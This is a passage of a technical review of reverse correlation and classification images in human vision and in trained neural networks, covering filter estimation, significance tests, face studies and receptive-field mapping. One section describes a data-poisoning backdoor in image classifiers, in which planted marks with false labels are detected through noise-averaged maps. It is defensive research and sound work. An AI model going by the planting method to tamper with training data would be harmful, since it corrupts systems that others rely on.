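The sum runs over all values of x, which in practice means over the bins of a histogram. The result is the information, in bits, that a "yes" gives about the filter's output. In the example it is 0.81 bits for the first pixel and 0.71 for the second. No filter can have a higher value than the one the observer uses, because the answer depends on the image only through that filter's output. A different filter gives similar outputs to images that the observer treats differently, and so loses information. (With only six images, some other filters tie with the right one, but a large and varied set breaks such ties.)

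No formula gives the best filter, so a computer has to search for it. *Maximally informative dimensions*, an earlier account of the method, applied it to a simulated cell from the visual cortex. The search used a "temperature" that started high and gradually fell. At a high temperature, the computer sometimes accepted a worse filter, which helped it avoid settling on one that was better than similar filters but not the best overall.

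### When the better estimators mislead

Landolfi and Neri also found plausible situations in which the best-performing methods gave misleading results, and they warn that ignoring these situations could lead to gross misinterpretation. The danger is greatest when the observer is not a template matcher, as a variation on the six images shows. In this variation, the observer still ignores the second pixel but now answers "yes" to half of the images whose first pixel is dark or bright and to 10% of those whose first pixel is average.

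Logistic regression gives the first pixel a weight of −0.6 and the second a weight of +0.4. The observer seems to look for a dark pixel next to a bright one, which is wrong about both pixels. More trials would make these weights more precise but would not correct them. Photographs can therefore produce a clear and believable template that is wrong. In white Gaussian noise, the same observer would produce a blank image, and the researcher could at least tell that something was missing.

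Comparing the model's predictions with the observer's answers can expose the error. For the image with both pixels at zero, the logistic model predicts "yes" 36% of the time, but the observer answers "yes" only 10% of the time. Overall accuracy is a weaker check, because a wrong template can still predict many answers correctly when the pixels of natural images are strongly correlated.

Maximally informative dimensions would work for this observer, since a curve that is high at both ends is still a function of one filter's output. But if the observer uses several filters, such as shifted copies of a template, a search for one filter returns the single most informative direction, which depends on the images as well as the observer. The method can search for several filters at once, but this requires far more data. With 15 histogram bins per filter, three filters require 3,375 bins, so an experiment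 with 10,000 trials would average only about three trials per bin.

*Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) lists another method that accepts any kind of stimulus. It adds products of pairs of pixels to the logistic model:

P("yes") = F(k₀ + k · s + sᵀQs)

Here s is the stimulus, k holds the ordinary weights, and the matrix Q holds the weights on pairs of pixels, including the square of each pixel. This model reproduces the answers for the six images exactly by giving a weight of 2.2 to the square of the first pixel and zero to the square of the second. Because there are so many pairs, the method is practical only for small images or with strong assumptions about Q.

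### An artificial edge inside a photograph

Another design avoids most of these statistical problems. The experimenter inserts a small artificial edge into a photograph and adds controlled noise only there, and the person judges the edge. The analysis averages only this noise, whose statistics can be as simple as necessary, while the photograph provides a natural context. By Stein's lemma, the kernel still depends on the base image, so differences between kernels measured in different photographs reflect the effect of context.

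In *Global Properties of Natural Scenes Shape Local Properties of Human Edge Detectors*, Neri (2011) used this approach to test whether the meaning of a scene affects how people process a small edge within it. In the standard account of vision, the brain first extracts edges with many small detectors and only later works out what the scene contains. If so, the detectors should work the same way whether or not the person understands the scene.

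The effect of a scene's meaning is hard to isolate, because changing the scene usually changes its contrast and edges too. Turning a photograph upside down avoids much of this problem, because it makes the scene harder to interpret but preserves the power at every frequency and orientation and the tilt of each edge. Inversion isn't a perfect control, since it also moves the sky to the bottom and makes the light seem to come from below.

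Some properties of the edge detectors did not change with context. Others changed significantly, and Neri attributes these changes solely to people's interpretation of the scene, not to simpler image statistics. On this evidence, a filter measured on a blank background does not fully describe how people detect even something as basic as an edge. But the kernel describes the whole process that leads to an answer, so the change need not occur in the earliest detectors. People might use the output of the same detectors differently when they understand the scene.

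Neri (2017) used a later version of the design in *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes*, with a small striped patch and noise that varied in orientation. The motivation was that the strength of an edge in the retinal image is a poor guide to its importance. A shadow can produce a sharp edge that isn't the boundary of any object, while the outline of a grey cat on a grey carpet may be almost invisible.

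Experiments can also change what viewers know while keeping the image the same, which is a stricter control than inversion. *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors* (2018) used two-tone images, black-and-white pictures that look like meaningless patches until the viewer learns what they show. People judged small edges placed in these images before and after learning what the objects were, and this knowledge affected how well they detected faint edges. A second experiment, with new observers, measured the smallest difference in tilt they could report for edges that were aligned with the object's contour and for edges that were not. Because these experiments measured thresholds rather than templates, either a sharper template or lower internal noise could explain an improvement.

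Basic sensitivity to edges may depend less on context. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* (2025) compared how different kinds of noise hide edges in photographs and isolated edges on a plain background. Across noise types, sensitivity in photographs correlated at 0.97 with sensitivity to coarse isolated edges and at 0.89 with sensitivity to medium ones. The correlation for the finest edges was only 0.51 and not statistically significant. These figures are uncertain because, judging from the p-values, each correlation rests on only six kinds of noise. Still, the close match for coarse and medium edges suggests that plain backgrounds can be enough to find out which noise hides an edge, even if they miss the effects of meaning that Neri found.

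## Tests of whether a classification image contains any signal

Reverse correlation produces an image even if the observer pressed the keys at random, because an average of finitely many noise fields is never exactly flat. The leftover pattern can look meaningful. People readily see faces in clouds and stains, and a researcher who knows what the observer was looking for may see it in the noise too. Smoothing makes this mistake more likely because it merges isolated specks into blobs the size of an eye or a mouth.

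### Tests on pixels and clusters

The simplest test divides each pixel's value by its standard error, which gives a *z score*. If the image is the mean noise on "A" trials minus the mean noise on "B" trials, then

z = pixel value / [σ √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n_A and n_B are the numbers of the two answers. If the answers have nothing to do with the noise, 5% of pixels will have a z score beyond ±1.96, the usual limit for p < 0.05. In an image of 10,000 pixels, that makes about 500 false hits.

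The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of pixels. This raises the limit to ±4.56 and keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it can miss a broad template. Suppose an observer gives weights of equal magnitude to all 10,000 pixels, and the image correlates at 0.9 with the template. The expected z score at each pixel then has a magnitude of only about 2.1, and about 60 pixels would pass the test.

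Smoothing helps to detect broad features, but it also clusters the false positives. If a researcher blurs an image of pure noise using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and recalculates the z scores, about 500 pixels still fall outside ±1.96. They now form about 20 blobs, which look much more like features than scattered pixels do.

*Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images* (Chauvin et al., 2005) recommends two tests based on random field theory, which predicts how often smooth noise exceeds a given level. The pixel test sets a limit for single pixels, about ±4.2 in this example. The cluster test uses a lower limit, finds connected regions that exceed it, and checks whether any region is larger than chance would produce. A significant cluster is evidence of signal somewhere in the region, but it doesn't show that every pixel there contains signal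 or that the region's outline is exact.

Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, point out that the researcher has to choose the filter, the starting threshold and the type of test. The pixel test suits small, strong features, and the cluster test suits broad, weak ones. Someone who tries several combinations and reports the best will get false positives more than 5% of the time.

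Cluster tests also have a poor record in brain imaging, where a study by Eklund and colleagues, discussed in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Journal Club on “Cluster Failure”*, found inflated false-positive rates. The risk should be smaller in reverse correlation, because the experimenter generates the noise and can calculate its smoothness instead of estimating it.

A strict test may detect no signal in one person's data. In *Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults*, the pixel test covered 4,275 pixels of each person's smoothed image and found none significant in any of them. The researchers therefore pooled the images within each age group, after checking that individual images agreed with the group image. One set of 31 images had a mean correlation of 0.33 with its group image. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each image contributes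 to the group average, so even 31 images of pure noise would have a correlation of about 0.18 with theirs.

### Shuffled answers and held-out trials

A *permutation test* doesn't require a theory of smooth noise. The computer shuffles the answers among trials with the same signal, so that any link between noise and answer is accidental, and recalculates the image. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and records the largest absolute z score in each shuffled image. A pixel in the real image is significant if its absolute z score exceeds 95% of these maxima. This threshold automatically accounts for the number of pixels and the smoothing, as long as the computer repeats every step of the analysis on each shuffle. If the experiment showed each noise field twice, the two answers to each field have to stay together when shuffled.

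Nichols and Hayasaka compared methods on brain images and found that permutation was substantially better than random field theory when the images were not very smooth or there was little data. More elaborate versions of the Bonferroni correction were little better than the original.

Another test, used by Roop and colleagues, is to predict the observer's answers on trials left out of the estimate. A classification image that contains only noise predicts no better than guessing. If an observer says "yes" on 70% of trials, always guessing "yes" is right 70% of the time, so the predictions have to be right on more than 70% of trials.

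Even an accurate template predicts many answers wrongly. If an unbiased observer's internal noise is as strong as the external noise, the true template predicts 75% of answers on trials without a signal, and an estimate whose correlation with that template is 0.5 predicts about 62%. The 56% to 61% that Roop and colleagues reported for one person who looked for faces in noise is therefore respectable. With about 2,100 held-out trials, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so even 56% is well above chance.

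### Why every result looks like a face

In social psychology, the base image is usually a blurred average of several faces. On each trial, the participant sees two versions, one with a noise pattern added and the other with the same pattern subtracted, and picks the one that better fits a given description. The researcher averages the chosen noise patterns and adds the result to the base image.

According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, the base image cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. But it also guarantees that the result looks like a face, even if the person chose at random. When the noise slightly darkens a brow or lifts a corner of the mouth, viewers are likely to see an expression or a personality trait.

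Display scaling can make an accidental pattern look as strong as a real one. After 1,000 random choices, the averaged noise has only about 3% of the contrast of a single noise pattern, but common software stretches it to match the brightness range of the base face image. Researchers can guard against this by displaying the averaged noise without the face, next to images made from random choices and scaled the same way.

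The base image also inflates correlations between finished images. If the base image and the scaled noise contribute equally to the variance across pixels, two images from people who answered at random will correlate at about 0.5. Researchers should therefore calculate correlations from the noise alone.

### infoVal

Brinkman and colleagues devised *infoVal* (informational value) to test a whole image at once. They treat the averaged noise as a vector and calculate its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If a person keeps choosing similar patterns, the patterns reinforce one another and the vector is long. When choices are random, the patterns largely cancel, although the length never reaches zero.

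To find out what length to expect by chance, the computer simulates 10,000 people who answer at random, using the same stimuli and number of trials as the experiment. Then

infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the simulated lengths from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so infoVal can be read as a z score. Brinkman and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the observer answered at random if infoVal exceeds 1.96.

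They tested the measure on simulated participants who picked the brighter of two noise patterns on some trials and answered at random on the others. With 1,000 trials per participant and 1,000 participants at each level, these proportions passed:

| Random answers | infoVal above 1.96 | infoVal above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.5% | 87.3% |
| 75% | 55.8% | 28.6% |
| 87.5% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
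| 100% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

The last row gives the false-positive rates. In a second simulation, with 100 to 1,000 trials and signals that covered all or part of the image, the rate for the lower limit stayed between 3.0% and 5.4%. Brinkman and colleagues expected 5%, but a normal distribution would give 2.5%, because only unusually long images count as significant and 2.5% of values lie above 1.96. A researcher can avoid assuming a particular distribution by counting how many of the 10,000 simulated images are longer than the real one.

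Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on “Quantifying the informational value of classification images”*, reported two errors in the original computer code. The code used a different definition of length, which they expected to matter little because the two lengths correlated at 0.995. They also said that the code left out the factor 1.4826, and adding it lowered the false-positive rate to 0.6%. In an *Erratum* the following year, Schmitz, Rougier and colleagues withdrew the second criticism because the software function for the MAD already includes the factor. They had applied it twice in the comment's corrected figures, so the rates in the table are probably close to right.

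A classification image can have a significant infoVal and still be inaccurate. For white noise on 28 × 28 pixels, the expected infoVal reaches 1.96 when the signal-to-noise ratio S is about 78, but the image then correlates with the template at only about 0.3. If internal noise equals external noise and the observer performs near chance, S reaches 78 after about 250 trials, while a correlation of 0.9 requires about 10,500 trials.

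Brinkman and colleagues also tested 62 people in a laboratory and 89 online. In each of 1,000 trials, participants chose the more male or the more female of two versions of a gender-neutral face. Although the task was easy to understand, only 68% of the laboratory images and 54% of the online ones had an infoVal above 1.96. Other people rated images with higher infoVals as more typical of the intended gender. Among 67 people who repeated the task, infoVal explained 63% of the variation in how closely a person's two images matched.

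Most people scored between 3 and 4, which Brinkman and colleagues equate with 50% to 75% random answers. Real people have internal noise, which the simulated participants lacked, so these scores don't necessarily mean that people were careless on most trials. A low score can also come from someone who has no clear idea of what the face should look like.

More trials help only if participants keep paying attention. If they pay attention for 150 trials and then answer at random, a 300-trial experiment would detect the signal in almost everyone in the simulation where the signal covers a quarter of the image. Brinkman and colleagues estimate that a 500-trial experiment would detect it in about 74%, because the extra trials add only noise. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* describes ways to detect such problems, including checks for order effects and for participants who don't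 comply with the task, but notes that studies of the reliability of face images remain rare.

### When new participants rate group images

Many face studies have two phases. Researchers first average the images from everyone in a condition, and new participants then rate these group images. For example, Dotsch and colleagues (2008) asked Dutch participants to choose the more Moroccan-looking of two faces. Raters judged the group image from more prejudiced people to be more criminal-looking and less trustworthy.

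The raters all see the same few images, which is a statistical problem because two group images differ by chance even if the people who produced them have identical templates. If one image has a slightly downturned mouth, most raters may find it less friendly, and a test that treats only the raters as a random sample will count their agreement as evidence of a difference between the conditions.

Suppose there is no real difference, but accidents in the noise make the two images differ in apparent trustworthiness by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Suppose also that the difference between one rater's two ratings varies around this amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The false-positive rate then depends on the number of raters:

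| Raters | False-positive rate at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 28% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 400 | 75% |

More raters make the problem worse because they measure the accidental difference more precisely. Only more people in the first phase, or more trials per person, can reduce it.

Cone and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2021. An earlier plan, on the Center for Computational Sciences' page *Brown-Iannuzzi, Jazmin*, proposed simulations that treated participants separately, averaged them, or combined them into smaller groups. Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66% of past research might have inflated false-positive rates, according to *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024). The estimate does not measure how many findings are false.

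Cone and colleagues recommend having raters judge the individual images, so that the analysis includes the variation between the people who produced them. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* (2026) follows this advice, basing all its analyses on 527 individual images and showing group images only as illustrations. Averaging the images within small subgroups is a compromise that gives several clearer images per condition.

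Some researchers still use group images. *How do people perceive listeners?* (2025) acknowledges the problem but argues that many studies have used subgroup images to reproduce effects found with group images. This is good evidence for the effects in those studies, but it can't show that a new difference between two group images is real. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* instead checked whether the physical similarity between group images matched both the predictions and the ratings. It matched both in two of the three studies and in all three combined. Agreement with the ratings is weak evidence, since raters also respond to accidental differences, but agreement with predictions made in advance is harder to explain by chance.

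Individual images avoid the error but are much noisier. In the first experiment by Schmitz and colleagues, 66 Americans chose the most Chinese-looking face, and the average infoVal of their individual images was below 1.96 in all three versions of the task. But raters gave the three group images an average of 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Individual images that fail the test can therefore still contain a shared signal.

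Schmitz and colleagues tried to improve individual images by showing 12 or 20 faces per trial instead of two, which makes it more likely that one of them matches what the person has in mind. With the same total of 720 faces, image quality was similar, but the task took about 6 minutes instead of 11. In a second experiment, with 300 people and equal time, raters gave the new method's individual images an average of 2.81, compared with 2.28 for the two-face method.

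### Letters and faces in pure noise

A recognisable classification image is more impressive when the noise was shown without a base image. In 2003, Gosselin and Schyns told people that half of the images they were about to see contained a letter S, although every image was pure white noise. The classification images resembled an S. Unless the resemblance is a chance pattern, the people must have given more weight to noise that looked like an S. This supports the idea that they compared the noise with an internal template.

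An S-like classification image doesn't show that the observer consciously saw the letter. Someone who never saw an S but said "yes" whenever a patch was slightly S-like would produce the same image, and researchers have obtained digit-like images from artificial networks in the same way. The image also doesn't show that the brain stores a picture like the one on the screen. The template may exist only because of the instructions, and the image may be an average over several sizes and positions of the letter. A person might also use different weights when a real S is present.

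Judging the resemblance by eye is risky, especially after smoothing. A better test is to choose a picture of the letter S before the experiment, multiply it by the classification image pixel by pixel, and add up the products. The sum is a single number, so there is no need to correct for testing thousands of pixels. In an image of 50 × 50 pixels, the length test behind infoVal needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 139 for an expected z score of 1.96. The match with the chosen picture needs a ratio of only 43, even if that picture correlates with the person's template at just 0.3. As a control, other people could look for a different letter in the same noise fields. Their classification images should match that letter better than the S.

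The number of "yes" answers does not show whether an observer used a template, because someone who often reports a face regardless of the noise would produce a classification image with no face in it. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* used reverse correlation to investigate whether some people who report faces in noise are more likely than others to pick up on accidental face-like patterns.

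## Experiments on artificial networks

Most of the practical limits on reverse correlation with human observers don't apply to trained networks. Borji and Lin ran a million small noise images through a large network in about two minutes, while a person would need months of full-time work to complete as many trials. A network also gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so it has no internal noise unless the researcher adds some. For each image, it produces a score for every class, which provides more information than its final choice alone.

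Researchers can also check an estimated kernel against the network itself. For a linear classifier or a first-layer unit, they can compare the kernel with the true weights. For a deep network in Gaussian noise, they can compare the kernel of a class score with the gradient of that score averaged over the noise, since the two must match by Stein's lemma. If they differ by more than sampling error, either the noise was not Gaussian or the code contains a mistake.

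Binary or clipped noise can bias the estimate more for a network than for a person, because a network has no internal noise to soften the abrupt change in its final choice at a decision boundary.

### Digit-like maps from white noise

Borji and Lin presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. Most of its networks were small even for that time. The main one was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and then pools the results, keeping only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. It had two layers of filters and correctly classified 99.2% of test images from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits.

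Borji and Lin showed this network a million images of white noise, sorted them by the digit the network assigned, and averaged each group. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. When they fed the ten averages back to the network, it classified all but the 8 correctly and classified the 8 as a 2. The averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. This roughly matches the theory, since an ideal two-way experiment with this many pixels needs 5,250 trials for a correlation of 0.9.

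To measure how much information the maps contained, Borji and Lin used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by all ten maps, pixel by pixel, and chose the map with the largest sum. They did the same with maps from logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight per pixel for each digit, and with two other sets of templates:

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
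| Maps from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Maps from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so all four sets contain information about the digits. But the scores are a poor measure of how well a map describes its classifier. Logistic regression is linear, and with only two digits its map would have the same shape as the difference between its two sets of weights. With ten digits and Gaussian noise, the average for digit k is a mixture of such differences:

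mean noise for k = (σ²/p_k) × Σ c_kj (w_k − w_j)

Here w_k holds the weights for digit k, p_k is the share of noise images that the classifier labels k, and c_kj is larger when more of the noise falls near the boundary between k and j. If the classifier labels most of the noise 8, as the convolutional network did, the map for another digit may mainly contrast that digit with 8. Dividing by p_k also gives the rarest answers the strongest maps, which distorts the results when the digit with the largest sum is chosen. Using the maps to predict the network's own answers to new noise images would be more informative.

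### Do recognisable maps suggest human-like processing?

The maps from logistic regression did not look like digits. Neither did those from a network without convolution or from a recurrent network, which takes in the image piece by piece. Borji and Lin infer that convolutional networks may extract features the way the human visual system does, and so share its mechanisms and biases.

The evidence for this is weak because no person judged the same noise images, so there was no human map for comparison. Borji and Lin say the closest work to theirs is perhaps *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), which did estimate templates from people's answers and tried to transfer them to object-recognition systems.

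The architecture alone could explain why the maps look like digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere and pools neighbouring outputs, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar influence, and the map has smooth strokes that look like handwriting. Logistic regression can give every pixel a different weight. Pixels near the border are black in almost every digit, so training hardly changes their weights, which can stay near their random starting values. The resulting map looks speckled, but the speckle does little harm when classifying real digits, and in this experiment the less recognisable maps were the better templates.

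Results from a second dataset, CIFAR-10, also count against the inference. It contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Borji and Lin showed a larger convolutional network a million colour noise images, and the resulting maps did not resemble the classes. They suggest this is because MNIST digits are better aligned than CIFAR-10 objects. If so, a recognisable map reflects the dataset at least as much as the kind of network. The unrecognisable maps still classified 23.7% of test photographs correctly, not far below the 28.7% for the average training image of each class.

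### A map for noise is not a map for digits

Borji and Lin also tested whether the maps could change the network's classifications. They mixed each map with a noise image or a real digit and counted how often the network classified the mixture as the map's digit (chance is 10%). For comparison, they repeated the test with the average training image of each digit.

| Share of the added pattern in the mixture | Map added to noise | Map added to a digit | Average digit added to noise | Average digit added to a digit |
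|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.7% | 10.2% | 84.2% | 28.0% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 21.4% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |

The maps influenced the network's answers to noise but had almost no effect on its answers to real digits until they made up most of the image. A real digit is strong evidence for its own class, so any pattern would be less likely to change the network's answer to a digit than its answer to noise. Still, the average digit changed the network's answers to real digits far more often than the map did.

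The mathematics in *Mad Max* (2018) helps to explain why a map from noise may transfer so badly. Many deep networks, including standard convolutional ones, can be written as a set of linear templates that change with the image:

class scores = M(x) · x + c(x)

Here x is the image, each row of M(x) is the template for one class, and c(x) is a set of constants. In a network with rectification and max pooling, M(x) stays the same within a small region of similar images and changes at its edge. M(x) is the gradient of the scores, so reverse correlation with Gaussian noise estimates the average of M(x) over the noise images. A clean digit may lie in a region with quite different templates.

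### Classes that no noise image reaches

A network doesn't assign noise images evenly to its classes. In one experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network classified 484,047 of a million noise images as bags and only three as sandals. The average for sandals is still mostly random error because it includes so few images.

The problem was much worse with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin gave seven pretrained networks a million noise images and found that between 539 and 999 classes received none, depending on the network. The best maps, from ResNet152, classified 0.18% of 50,000 photographs correctly, where chance is 0.1%. This effect is small but not an accident, since the standard error at chance is about 0.014 percentage points. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put every noise image in a single class, which left a template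 classifier only one map to choose from, and it did no better than chance.

The noise images measured 32 × 32 pixels, although the networks were trained on 224 × 224 images. Borji and Lin also built the noise from patterns in the CIFAR-10 photographs, so it was not white. Both choices may have affected which classes the networks assigned no noise images to.

Borji and Lin expect more samples to improve the results, but adding more images of the same kind would be inefficient. If a million images were spread evenly across 1,000 classes, each class would receive 1,000. For a linear classifier in white noise, that is enough for a correlation of about 0.89 between the average of a class's images and its template. But a class that receives none of a million images probably has a rate below three per million, so collecting 1,000 images for it would take more than 300 million trials.

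Other networks also default to a single answer in strong noise. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified practically every photograph as a bottle once the added noise was strong enough. The category they chose most often usually differed between noise and other kinds of distortion, and did not simply reflect how common each category was in the training data.

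There are two better ways to estimate kernels for the empty classes. One is to relate the noise to the class scores instead of the final choice, because every image has a score for every class. The other is to add weaker noise to a photograph of the class, which keeps the network's answers near the boundary the researcher wants to study. The kernel then describes how the network behaves on images close to that photograph, which is usually more useful than how it behaves on noise alone.

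### Noise made from the training images

To reduce the number of trials needed, Borji and Lin also tried noise that already contained faint traces of the training images. For MNIST, they described 60,000 digits as sums of 960 small wave patterns, found the 250 combinations that accounted for most of the variation, and mixed them at random. The resulting maps looked more like digits and classified 35.5% of test images correctly, up from 25.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 21.7%.

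They then generated the noise with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their training images. They stopped the training early so that the output contained only hints of digits. With this noise, about 100 images were enough to produce recognisable maps.

Part of the shape in these maps comes from the noise, so they are less informative than they look. Suppose a network recognises a 0 only by the dark pixel in its centre. In images from an autoencoder, a dark centre tends to come with a bright ring, so the average of the images that the network classifies as 0 will contain the whole ring. This is the usual blur from correlated noise. The covariance correction is unlikely to remove it, because noise designed to look like digits is not Gaussian and varies very little in most directions.

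### A patch planted in the training data

A more practical use of the maps is to look for tampering. In a data-poisoning attack, someone adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The network learns to associate the mark with that label but classifies unmarked images normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the attack.

Borji and Lin planted three such marks. They put a 3 × 3 cross in the top left corner of half of the 0s and relabelled them as 1s, and put a c-shaped mark in the top right corner of half of the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. In CIFAR-10, they put an H in the top right corner of half of the bird images and relabelled them as cats. The two digit networks were almost perfect on clean digits but misclassified every test digit that carried the mark. In all three cases, the classification images showed the location of the mark. The classification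 images for digits otherwise resembled those from the untampered network.

The large number of trials makes this possible. If a class receives 100,000 noise images, the standard error at each pixel is only 0.3% of the noise's standard deviation, so a shift of 2% would stand out. Borji and Lin compared the maps with the gradient of the network's error, averaged over the training images, which showed the mark much more faintly. One likely reason is that a network makes almost no error on images it classifies with confidence, so the gradients for those images are close to zero.

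All three marks were in a fixed corner, where MNIST images are normally empty, so a strong weight there is suspicious. A mark that appeared in random places would leave a fainter trace spread across those places. If the network responded only to two marks together, each mark alone might leave little trace in a first-order map. Three successful cases also don't provide a false-alarm rate, which an inspector would need before rejecting a network because of an odd spot in its map.

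### Averages for single units

Reverse correlation also works on units inside a network. Borji and Lin recorded the responses of single units to a million random patterns and calculated their spike-triggered averages. In the first layer, the averages looked exactly like the trained weights.

Given enough trials in Gaussian noise, the estimated filter must match the first-layer unit's weights, because the unit is a single linear filter followed by a function that never decreases. The match confirms that the code works and that there were enough trials. It adds no new information about the network, because the researcher can read the weights directly from the network's file.

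Deeper units are harder to interpret. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the outputs of several first-layer filters after rectification, which replaces negative outputs with zero. Its input and kernel are

input = Σ v_j max(0, w_j · n + b_j)

kernel = Σ v_j p_j w_j

where v_j is the second-layer weight on filter j, b_j is the filter's constant, and p_j is the fraction of noise images that make the filter active. The kernel is one blended picture, and it depends on the strength of the noise because p_j does.

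Averaging the noise can give a blank result for a unit that responds strongly to edges, because filters with opposite contrast preferences can cancel. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a second-layer unit in AlexNet that takes input from two such first-layer filters. Using only these two inputs, Fu showed that a light square on a dark background and its negative produced almost the same output. If the two filters were exact opposites, w and −w, with equal weights, they would cancel completely in the average. The energy unit in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* is a similar case.

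Pooling blurs the kernel. Suppose a filter has weights of 1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels, and a unit takes the larger of the filter's outputs at two adjacent positions. The two copies of the filter are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and the kernel is their average, (0.5, 0, −0.5). The unit appears to compare pixels two steps apart and ignore the one between them, even though both copies use that pixel.

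Some units rarely respond to noise. Suppose the output of a unit's filter has a standard deviation of 1 across noise images. If the unit's constant is −3, it responds to about one image in 740, and estimating its kernel equally precisely takes more than fifty times as many images as with a constant of zero. If the constant is −6, it responds to about one image in a billion, so a million trials will almost certainly produce no responses.

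Borji and Lin found that some units in their CIFAR-10 network were silent in noise, so they replaced the network's rectifying functions with tanh, an S-shaped function that also passes on negative values. This produced averages for the silent units, but they describe the altered network. In the original network, a unit that is silent in noise might still respond strongly to a photograph.

A second-order analysis can recover filters that cancel in the average. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied it to artificial units modelled on complex cells, using 500,000 random colour frames of 10 × 10 pixels. Each of the four units shown had several excitatory and several suppressive features. With 300 values per frame, the covariance matrix had 45,150 distinct entries, whereas for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels it would have more than 11 billion.

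Natural stimuli activate deep units better than noise does, but correlations within these stimuli distort filter estimates made by simple averaging. *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics* (2017) showed, in a model of hearing whose filters were known exactly, that the average of the sounds that strongly activated a unit differed markedly from the unit's true filter.

### Maps from bars, checked against gradients

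According to the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), early units in convolutional networks respond to edges, and later ones respond to more complex textures over larger regions. This suggests that simple test stimuli work less well in deeper layers. Fu tested this with bars, which physiologists have used since the 1950s to find a neuron's receptive field, the region where a stimulus can affect its response.

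Fu showed 33,984 black and white bars to units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, three networks dating from 2012 to 2015. The bars varied in length, width, position and orientation. For each unit, Fu kept the bars that produced at least half of the unit's largest response to any bar and summed them, weighted by response. The sum shows where the unit responds but not which pattern it prefers.

For comparison, Fu searched 50,000 photographs for the 100 patches that excited each unit most. Fu then used *guided backpropagation* to trace the response back to the pixels, discarding negative values at each rectifying step. To check the result, Fu covered small parts of the same patches with random pixels and measured how the response changed. The two methods gave almost identical maps, but they used the same patches, so their agreement doesn't show how the unit responds to other images.

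In the second layer of AlexNet, the horizontal positions of the fields from bars and from photographs correlated at 0.81 for excitation and 0.56 for suppression. The correlations fell in later layers of both AlexNet and VGG16, but rose and fell irregularly in ResNet18. Part of the decline in AlexNet may be statistical, because most reference fields in its deeper layers lay near the centre, and a correlation shrinks when one variable hardly varies. But the overlap between the two kinds of map also decreased after the second layer, and many bar maps were visibly in the wrong place.

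Weak responses to bars are a likely cause. In AlexNet, every unit responded more strongly to its best photograph than to any bar, and the best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best patches. Many units had blank maps because no bar produced a positive response.

Colour explained some of the failures. One unit in AlexNet's third layer responded most strongly to a magenta spot near the centre of its receptive field, but mapping with black and white bars placed the field to one side. Mapping with coloured bars located it correctly. On average, though, adding colour did not stop the decline in deeper layers.

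Fu did not test random noise, but random noise may have the same weakness, since white noise rarely contains the textures and shapes that excite deep units. The magenta unit shows that a poor stimulus can produce not only a blank map but also a plausible map in the wrong place. More trials with the same stimulus would not have corrected this error.

### Bubbles and what they measure

Noise can also hide parts of an image instead of changing its brightness. In the *bubbles* method, which Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001, the observer sees the image on each trial through a mask with a few randomly placed, soft-edged holes. The researcher adds up the masks from correct trials and divides the sum, point by point, by the sum of the masks from all trials. The result is high where seeing that part of the image helped the observer answer correctly.

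In 2004, Murray and Gold worked out what this image shows for a linear observer with no bias:

bubbles image = u + v × [b ∗ b ∗ (template × signal difference)]

Here u and v are constants, b is the shape of one bubble, and ∗ stands for blurring. The formula multiplies the template by the difference between the two signals, pixel by pixel, then blurs the product twice with the bubble's shape.

The bar observer from the first section had the template (0, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0), and the two stimuli differed only at the middle pixel. The product of the template and the difference between the stimuli is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so the negative weights disappear. If a bubble has the profile (0.5, 1, 0.5), blurring the product twice gives (0.25, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.25). The neighbouring pixels now seem to help, although the observer gives them negative weights. A classification image would show the true signs. One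 can calculate the bubbles image from the classification image and the two signals, but the reverse is not generally possible.

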